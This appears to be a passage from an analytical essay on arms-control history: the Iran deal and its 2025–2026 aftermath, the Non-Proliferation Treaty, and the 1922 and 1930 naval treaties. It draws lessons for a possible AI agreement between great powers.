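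The concession applied only to Iran, and in paragraph 27 the Council declared that nothing in the deal should set a precedent for any other state. Snapback also provided no way to punish one of the powers. If the United States failed to lift its sanctions, Iran could complain, but the only penalty the procedure could impose was the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Iran's real remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, and it had warned in writing that it would do so if the sanctions came back.

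### A great power leaves

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and ordered American sanctions restored. The UN Security Council (2018) noted that the IAEA had continued to send it reports on the deal in February and May. Inspectors had found Iran within the deal's main limits, but Trump objected to its terms because some of the limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. These were largely the subjects that, according to Singh, the six powers had set aside to reach any agreement.

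The United States could leave the deal easily. President Obama had treated it as a political commitment and had not asked the Senate to approve it as a treaty, which the Senate would almost certainly have refused to do. In Resolution 2231 the Council only "urges" full implementation of the deal, so American lawyers could argue that they had no legal duty to stay in it. The United States would also have vetoed any Council resolution against its withdrawal.

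The remaining parties said they would preserve the deal, and the Europeans tried several ways to maintain its benefits for Iran. In August 2018 the European Union made it illegal for European companies to obey the American sanctions. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a company that would let exporters trade with Iran without sending money across borders. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. French officials also discussed a credit line of $15 billion, to be repaid in oil, but the United States would not exempt it from sanctions.

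These efforts failed because governments could not make companies trade with Iran. Large European banks and oil companies earned far more in the United States than they could in Iran, and they needed dollars for much of their other business. The French company Total left a major Iranian gas project within months. China kept buying some Iranian oil, but not enough to make up for what Iran had lost.

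Iran observed the limits for another year and then began to break them in stages, saying it would comply again if the others kept their promises. It passed the 300 kg and 3.67% limits in July 2019. In February 2021 it restricted inspections, and in April it began enriching to 60%, a level with almost no civilian use.

Although it had left the deal, the United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The other powers could therefore deny Washington the benefits of the deal, but they could not make it rejoin.

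President Joe Biden wanted to return to the deal, and indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021. By then the original exchange was harder to repeat. Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which no American president could give without a treaty. Iran had also learned to build and run much better centrifuges, and dismantling them would not erase that knowledge. The talks stalled in 2022 over Iran's demand that the IAEA close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. That autumn Iran's crackdown on protesters and its supply of drones to Russia made a compromise even less attractive in the West.

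The withdrawal counts against the expectation that great powers keep promises in which they have a stake. The United States had shaped the deal more than any other member of the group, so by Cronberg's reasoning it should have been the least likely to spoil it. Yet it was the one that left, and a change of president was enough to make it do so.

However, a great power may find it easier to leave an agreement that limits an outsider than one that limits the great powers themselves. Withdrawing from the Iran deal did not immediately make the United States less secure, since Iran was much weaker and needed years to rebuild its programme. If the United States abandoned an agreement with China to restrict AI training, China could resume training at once. That threat might keep both countries in the agreement, unless one of them thought its lead was large enough to win the race that followed.

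### The bombing of 2025 and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, making the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Later that month Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, on the grounds that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

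The E3's right to use snapback would expire in October, so they notified the Council on 28 August. They offered, however, to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides did not reach agreement. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

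The snapback procedure worked as its designers intended. Russia and China, both permanent members, opposed the result but could not block it, so they refused to recognise it. Along with Iran, they argued that the E3 had lost the right to complain by failing to deliver the deal's economic benefits, and had skipped steps in the dispute procedure. A year later Russia's delegation told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue was closed, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Whether the resolution expired depends on whether the E3 validly triggered snapback, because under paragraph 9 the expiry date did not apply if snapback had already restored the sanctions.

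The disagreement soon had practical effects. A committee of Council members usually supervises UN sanctions, and a panel of experts investigates violations. The secretary-general proposed experts for the Iran panel, but the Council never approved them. In September 2026, Russia and China opposed an attempt to revive the committee's work (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September they vetoed an American draft resolution that would have extended the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

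The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) quotes the American delegate's accusation that the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia replied that the panel had no legal foundation because the snapback was illegal. France suggested that Western states might set up their own monitoring team, as happened after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024.

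In 2015 the powers gave up their veto over the return of sanctions but kept it over the later decisions needed to enforce them. A resolution also could not make Russian and Chinese officials search ships or freeze accounts. An AI agreement with automatic penalties would face the same problem if the states that had to impose them disputed that a breach had occurred.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Tehran and other cities. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, the export route for much of the Gulf's oil. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), a ceasefire took effect on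 8 April, and Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June. The memorandum gave them until 17 August to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but they missed that deadline.

The fighting has since continued at a lower level. In September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Talks through Qatar produced altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). In early December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. An Iranian naval commander said only five or six ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that the June memorandum could still be a basis for negotiation.

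Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence how much of the nuclear programme survives. The IAEA's last figure for uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kg, which its director general, Rafael Grossi, said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have been unable to check that stockpile since June 2025. They have visited some undamaged sites, including the power reactor at Bushehr, but none of the bombed ones. In November 2026 the agency reported that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Under the 2015 deal, inspectors had watched Iran's enrichment plants daily. The bombing did far more physical damage to the programme than the deal had, but it left outsiders knowing much less about what remained.

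On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. Iran's government said that American and Israeli attacks had caused the lack of access for which the board blamed it. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely. The United States still works with the E3, and in November the four jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The P5+1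 has in effect split between these four Western states and Russia and China, which defend Iran.

### Did the shared interest end?

Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 but voted against doing so in 2026, when Iran had far more highly enriched uranium and inspectors had far less access. If they had cared only about the danger of an Iranian bomb, they would have had more reason to report Iran in 2026 than in 2006.

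Russia and China may no longer mind if Iran gets a bomb. Their refusal to support even the monitoring of sanctions is consistent with this. But the reasons India Writes gave for their opposition to an Iranian bomb in 2015 still apply. Russia's nuclear arsenal would lose some of its distinction if more states had one, and China would still dislike a nuclear-armed Japan. Neither government has endorsed an Iranian weapon. Both have called for a political settlement of the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*.

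Other interests more likely came to outweigh this one. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia bought Iranian drones and had much less reason to help the United States with anything. China came to buy most of Iran's exported oil, at a discount that American sanctions helped to create. Both could also reasonably object to punishing Iran for excluding inspectors from sites that the United States had bombed. If this explanation is right, Russia and China would change their conduct towards Iran sharply if it began building a weapon. Iran has not done so in public view, so the explanation has not yet been tested.

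When Trump left the deal in 2018, he still wanted to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but he thought that sanctions, and later force, would achieve more than the limits Obama had accepted. The powers' common aim had been enough for an agreement only while they also agreed on the means and the United States was willing to keep its other disputes with Iran out of the talks.

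## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: two rivals cooperate to stop others

In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, both governments pressed South Africa to stop, and the test never took place. Bidgood presents the case as one of several in which the two countries, though military and ideological adversaries, cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. They had cooperated this way since the mid-1960s, when they began drafting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

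### An unequal treaty

Ireland and other states had called for a non-proliferation treaty since the 1950s, but the superpowers took longer to decide that widespread proliferation was a danger to them (Gibbons 2021). The treaty opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

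Under the treaty, only states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 may keep nuclear weapons. Those states are the five permanent members of the Security Council, and every other party must renounce the weapons.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to acquire them | Nobody |
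| II | All other parties | Not to acquire nuclear weapons | The IAEA, through Article III |
| III | All other parties | To accept inspection of their nuclear material | The IAEA, which can report a breach to the Security Council |
| IV | All parties | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and cooperate in its use | Nobody |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Nobody |

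Article II restricts states without nuclear weapons. Article VI is, in practice, a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate limits on themselves. Article I also restrains the five, because it bars them from giving nuclear weapons to their allies.

### Why neither superpower could act alone

In one common explanation, the treaty is a grand bargain in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In another, it is a cartel that protects the nuclear powers' advantage. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that both explanations are incomplete and use a game-theoretic model to combine them.

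According to the theory, most states that might build a bomb would prefer a world with few nuclear powers, and will abstain if they expect their rivals to abstain too. A few want the bomb whatever the others do, and if nobody stops them, their neighbours lose their reason to abstain. Somebody therefore has to coerce those few states, and during the Cold War only the superpowers could.

Coercion had serious drawbacks because some of the most likely holdouts were the superpowers' own allies. If the United States had threatened to stop protecting West Germany to keep it from building a bomb, the threat would have strained NATO, and America would have given up whatever a German bomb might have added to the alliance's strength. If the Soviet Union had meanwhile armed its own clients, or offered support to a state that Washington was punishing, the United States would have ended up weaker for its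 restraint. The Soviet Union faced the same risk. Acting together let them share the burden and protected each from exploitation by the other.

Even two superpowers lacked the resources to coerce dozens of countries, so joint pressure was feasible only if most states complied willingly. Those states complied partly because they expected the superpowers to pressure the rest.

Coe and Vaynman also explain why the treaty came so late. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped China's weapons programme until 1959, and the United States shared weapons technology with Britain. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both became much more difficult allies. After that, each superpower worried more about proliferation within its own camp and was more willing to make sacrifices to prevent it. Coe and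 Vaynman call the result "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at other states' expense.

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled a data set of cases in which a state failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and examined how the superpowers reacted. If the superpowers were colluding, neither should have helped a state that the other was trying to stop. The reactions supported the theory. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of scholarly reviews, summarises the evidence that the superpowers responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states to accept the treaty, and withheld "assistance, reassurance, or any support" from those that wanted a bomb.

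Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. The effect is hard to measure because a government that expects punishment may never start a weapons programme, and so would not appear among the cases of pressure. Their data are better evidence that the superpowers avoided undercutting each other than of how many bombs this prevented.

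### Bribes, threats and client states

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, had earlier worked out how the nuclear powers could divide their effort among so many countries. The model treats the treaty as a contract in which the powers compensate other states for giving up the right to build nuclear weapons.

Consider two neighbouring rivals. Let *z* stand for the intensity of their rivalry, which is what a state gains if it alone has the bomb and loses if only its neighbour does. Let *c* be the cost of building one. The powers offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. A state will join if

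*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

The reward and the penalty together must be worth at least as much as the net gain from arming. If the rivalry is worth 10 and a bomb costs 4, the reward and penalty must add up to at least 6. This condition is the same whether or not the neighbour joins the treaty. A further condition, which depends on the chance of getting caught, must hold to deter states from joining and then cheating.

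A single treaty has to offer every state the same terms, so terms generous enough for the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they need to join. Separate deals avoid this waste, but someone has to negotiate each one. Verdier shows that the most efficient solution combines the two. States with little to lose join on the treaty's terms alone, and those with more to lose get separate promises or threats. The powers leave out the states that would be too hard to win over, and may punish them.

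Countries such as Mexico and Senegal joined quickly because they had little reason to want a bomb. South Korea needed more persuasion in the 1970s, when it planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for weapons. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant, and something similar happened in Taiwan. Verdier also finds that a country's decision to join was statistically related to how much it stood to lose by complying and to the promises and threats it received.

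Verdier assumes that the powers act as a single player, so the model leaves out relations among them. Coe and Vaynman's theory is about how two enemies came to act that way. Verdier's assumption was reasonable for the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s, but it would poorly describe the powers' policy towards Iran today.

Vaynman has since cast doubt on one of the rewards in the grand bargain, access to civilian nuclear technology. Reviewing historical research in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), Vaynman notes that the United States was already providing this technology before the treaty, and that the treaty did not rule out similar help for states that stayed outside it. The offer mainly attracted countries without nuclear technology, which were not the ones Washington feared. The bargains that did more to prevent proliferation were often ones the United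 States forced on its allies.

### Parity, Germany and inconvenient friends

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubts that trouble with France and China caused the superpowers to change course. He gives more weight to strategic parity. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war that started in Europe could destroy the United States, so sharing nuclear weapons with European allies became much riskier. Both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe, and Nuti thinks this was partly why they agreed to oppose proliferation.

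Nuti also argues that the Soviet Union cared above all about Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said at the time that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Consistent with this remark, Moscow did not criticise India for testing a nuclear device in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

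This is a strong objection to Coe and Vaynman's account of the treaty's origins, but a weaker one to their account of how it worked. Parity can explain why Washington stopped wanting to share nuclear weapons, but there was still a danger that one superpower would restrain its allies while the other armed its own. Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had settled the wording of Article I.

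If Nuti is right, the superpowers needed a shared sense of vulnerability before they could cooperate even to restrict other states. That would make the treaty a less encouraging precedent for AI, where Hatz thinks the major powers do not yet meet a similar condition.

Alliances also hindered enforcement. The United States tried to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1970s, but needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that although Washington still objected to the programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Israel had already received similar treatment under an understanding between President Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons.

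The political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller defend these arrangements as another form of non-proliferation. They argue that a secret bomb is less likely than an open test to provoke a neighbour into building its own, and that the United States kept pressing for restraint after prevention had failed. Nuti replies that the arrangements compromised non-proliferation for more urgent aims. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the second is more useful for predicting when a power will enforce a rule. Russia likewise put other aims first when it protected Syria in 2017.

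The United States could find its allies harder to manage than the Soviet Union. After India's nuclear test, it set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed to control sales of sensitive technology. The Soviet Union supported the group early on, while France held out. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, complained that it was the "Western European allies who have been most troublesome", as quoted by Gavin and colleagues.

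In the same forum, Miller points out that this cooperation came late. The superpowers could have locked in their nuclear lead during the 1950s, when it was greatest. They agreed on the treaty only after China's nuclear test, and tightened export controls only after India's.

### The promise that nobody could enforce

Article VI contains no deadline, no inspections and no penalty. A state that thought the five nuclear-weapon states were ignoring it could complain to the Security Council, where each of the five has a veto. Perkovich writes in *The Brittle Nuclear Order* (2017) that no one can force these states to give up or reduce their weapons.

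The obligations on other states were much easier to enforce, at least when the permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq to dismantle its nuclear programme, and inspectors oversaw the work. From 2006 the Council imposed increasingly severe sanctions on North Korea, but these failed to disarm the country.

The superpowers probably never meant to keep their side of the treaty. In his introduction to the forum, Francis Gavin writes that it is unclear whether either took Article VI "all that seriously". By the first review conference in 1975, other countries were harshly criticising the lack of progress on disarmament. The world's stock of nuclear warheads nearly doubled between 1970 and 1986, to about 70,000.

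The number of nuclear warheads in the world has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow, beginning with the SALT talks, and cuts that they made on their own. Those agreements gave each side something in return for its restraint, whereas Article VI gave the five powers nothing they did not already have.

The other countries had some leverage at first, because the treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. They could have agreed to a short extension and made the next one depend on disarmament. Instead, the American delegation won an indefinite and unconditional extension at the 1995 conference, outmanoeuvring a large majority of states, according to *A subtle call to greatness*. Members still review the treaty every five years, but the five nuclear-weapon states no longer need the other members'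 votes to keep it in force.

This history gives the argument about AI its best support so far. The Syria and Iran agreements limited only outsiders, so those cases don't show how the same powers would have treated a limit on themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contained both kinds of obligation, and the superpowers enforced only the one on other states. The comparison is imperfect because a duty to negotiate is vaguer than a ban on acquiring a weapon, and a breach is harder to prove. But the superpowers largely wrote the treaty and chose to make their own obligation vague.

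### The 2026 review conference

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document. It was the third failure in a row, which had never happened before, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded there was no consensus and did not put the document forward. By then, Russia had apparently secured the removal of a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

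The five nuclear powers were more united in resisting limits on themselves. Flatoff and Kimball write that they worked together to "methodically eliminate" specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last:

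- the urgency of disarmament
- criticism of states that were expanding or modernising their arsenals
- a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which had expired in February
- moratoriums on producing material for nuclear weapons
- a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons

Only a call for "constructive dialogue" remained. The five did not get everything they wanted, since other countries defeated an American attempt to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

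According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the superpowers worked together to reach a consensus at the 1985 review conference, even though their arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq. In 2026 the powers could no longer agree on what to tell Iran or North Korea, though they still shared a reluctance to make certain commitments.

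### Does enforcement depend on the enforcers' own restraint?

After the conference the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear powers they were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations if the five ignored Article VI. Perkovich includes a similar claim in his outline of the logic behind the nuclear order, that the few states with nuclear weapons must show they are willing to eliminate them to keep nearly 200 states committed to that order. If this is right, a limit on outsiders cannot last unless the members eventually limit themselves, and the distinction between the two kinds of agreement matters less than it seems.

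There is little sign that disarmament by the nuclear powers has influenced other states' decisions about whether to build a bomb. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, describes the evidence linking disarmament steps to particular non-proliferation results as thin. Membership of the treaty grew through the 1970s and early 1980s, while the world's stock of warheads was still rising. Governments seem to have paid more attention to their neighbours than to the nuclear powers' arsenals. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that his country could build a bomb quickly, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one.

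Disarmament might even have made America's allies more likely to seek the bomb. Japan and South Korea went without it partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own nuclear weapons. Gavin notes that such promises required the protector to have more nuclear forces rather than fewer.

Resentment of the five has done more to make other states reluctant to accept new obligations than to make them leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil said in 2008 that it would not accept stricter inspections until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined.

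The damage could still grow, because Kaplow (2014) finds that states become more likely to violate an agreement when they learn that it has a poor record of compliance. The effect should be greater where a state's security depends on what others do. This suggests that a new nuclear state in the Middle East or East Asia would endanger the treaty more than another broken promise on disarmament would.

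Enforcement has depended much more clearly on the restraint in Article I. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) describes how the superpowers disagreed during the negotiations over nuclear sharing within alliances. The final text prohibits transferring nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", including an alliance. The United States gave up its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation, but it kept bombs under its own control on allied territory, and Russia still complains about them. The superpowers could not have asked other states to abstain while giving nuclear weapons to their allies. They therefore gave up the freedom to spread the weapons while keeping their own.

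That restraint now looks less secure. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation the system rested on. Chevreuil (2026) describes a renewed debate about "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington might let some allies build nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official who had raised the idea before taking office, has since said the United States would "strenuously oppose" it, but the worry persists because of the administration's wider approach.

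An AI agreement modelled on this treaty would let the United States and China keep their most capable systems while denying them to everyone else. Its version of Article I would have to require each government to stop its companies from selling such systems abroad, supplying the chips to build them, or releasing them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The superpowers did not sell nuclear bombs, so they had no such business to lose. AI companies have many foreign customers, so even an agreement that restricted only other states would make both countries lose money and influence.

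## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930: great powers limit their own fleets

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 of his own country's warships. He then listed the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap. Two earlier conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, had produced only resolutions asking governments to study arms limitation, and Hughes said the time for such resolutions had passed. Less than three months later the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that fixed the size of their battle fleets. By contrast, the nuclear powers later promised only to negotiate about their own weapons.

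The treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, the largest and most powerful warships of the time. Navies measured their size by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside.

### Why five navies agreed to stop

The three largest navies had fought on the same side in the First World War and were now building warships to compete with one another. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, name avoiding a costly arms race as a primary motive for the treaty. Each government also had its own reasons.

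The United States was building 15 new capital ships and could have had the world's strongest fleet within a few years. The navy's General Board, a group of senior officers, wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the board proposed to achieve this by letting all three countries keep building up to high ceilings. Hughes decided instead to stop construction at once. Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships, and Washington also wanted to end Britain's alliance with Japan. A separate pact on the Pacific replaced that alliance.

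Britain was deep in debt. Newspapers were attacking government waste and "the folly of the big battleship", as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George agreed with them about new capital ships. In return for the savings, Britain had to accept equality with the United States after more than a century as the leading naval power.

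Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy and could not win a building race against the United States, whose economy was many times larger. Its chief delegate, navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan's naval staff wanted at least 70% of American strength, which it thought necessary to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. Katō settled for 60% in exchange for a freeze on American and British bases in the western Pacific and permission to keep the new battleship *Mutsu*.

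France had largely stopped building battleships during the war and resented being ranked equal to Italy. It accepted a low limit on capital ships but refused a comparable one on submarines. Italy got equality with France, which it could not easily have achieved by building more ships.

### What the treaty limited

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
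| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Capital ships to eliminate, by Salmond's count | 30 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Eventual limit on capital ships (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

*Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, by New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), gives the count of ships to eliminate, which includes unfinished ships. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives the other figures. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the United States, Britain and Japan could not start building new capital ships until 1931.

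The powers had to sink or break up most of the surplus ships within 18 months of the treaty taking effect, but they could convert a few. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan also converted two hulls into carriers.

The treaty also forbade new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its positions in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, because the British restriction applied only east of the 110th meridian. The restrictions left Japan much safer in its own waters than the ratio of 5 to 3 alone would have.

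The treaty mainly limited its five members, but two articles also restricted outsiders. Shipyards in the five countries could not build oversized warships for anyone else, and the five could not give or sell their own warships to foreign navies.

### Cruisers, submarines and the London treaty

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships in the same proportions, but the powers could not agree. Britain proposed abolishing submarines, which had nearly cut off its food supply during the war. When that failed, Britain refused any limit on the ships that hunted them. According to Salmond, Britain argued that it had needed about 3,000 vessels to counter German submarines, though Germany had seldom had more than nine or ten near British coasts at once. The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers, which are fast warships smaller than battleships, but not their number.

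Competition therefore moved to cruisers and submarines. France and Japan used both to make up for their weakness in battleships, according to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927, mainly because the United States and Britain disagreed about cruisers. Three years later, with the Depression straining national budgets, a conference in London produced a treaty that extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. The treaty also took nine more capital ships out of the battle fleets, five of them British, three American and one Japanese. It set the following limits in tons, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces.

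| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan thus got almost exactly 70% overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the class its admirals cared about most. To soften this, the United States agreed not to complete any of its last three heavy cruisers before 1936.

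France and Italy did not accept these limits, because Italy demanded a fleet equal to France's and France refused. The other three worried about being bound while outsiders built freely. Under Article 21, any of the three could exceed its limits if it thought new ships built by a country outside the arrangement threatened its security. It had to tell the others how much it would build and why, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

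### How a deal can hold without inspectors

Neither treaty provided for inspectors or penalties. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) tries to explain how such agreements can work and why there are so few of them. It starts from the puzzle that rivals often fail to make a deal even though both should prefer one, since arming may leave them poorer but about as strong relative to each other as before. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can show that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect its arms.

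*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* models one state that decides whether to arm and another that watches it. Under a deal, the first state refrains from arming and the second gives it better terms in their other disputes. If the second state catches the first cheating, the deal ends and they return to what they would have done without it, such as an arms race or war. The paper's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, with similar results.

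A closed deal is one that each side checks only with its own intelligence. It can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.10, then 0.15 |
| τ | The chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
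| *S* | The surplus from the deal, which both sides lose if it collapses | 2 |
| *k* | The cost of one period of arming | 0.2 |
| *W* − *V* | How much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished | 10 |

The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose. The cheat can lose the surplus if its arming succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it. The right side is the cheat's temptation, the expected gain from success minus the cost of trying.

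Suppose, with invented numbers, that a period of secret arming has a 10% chance of success, and let τ be the chance that the other side detects the attempt. The temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.75. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The two are equal when τ is about 0.33, so the deal can hold if the chance of detection is at least about 33%.

If the chance of success rises to 15%, the temptation grows to 1.225 and the expected loss becomes 0.285 + 1.615τ, so the required chance of detection is about 58%. This example holds *S* and *W* − *V* fixed, but in the full model they can change with λ, because a state that can arm faster may also expect a different outcome if the deal collapses.

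The required detection also depends on the size of the prize. With a 10% chance of success, halving *W* − *V* to 5 reduces the required detection to about 5%. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a complete ban. One hidden bomb matters much less when each side has a hundred than when the other side has none.

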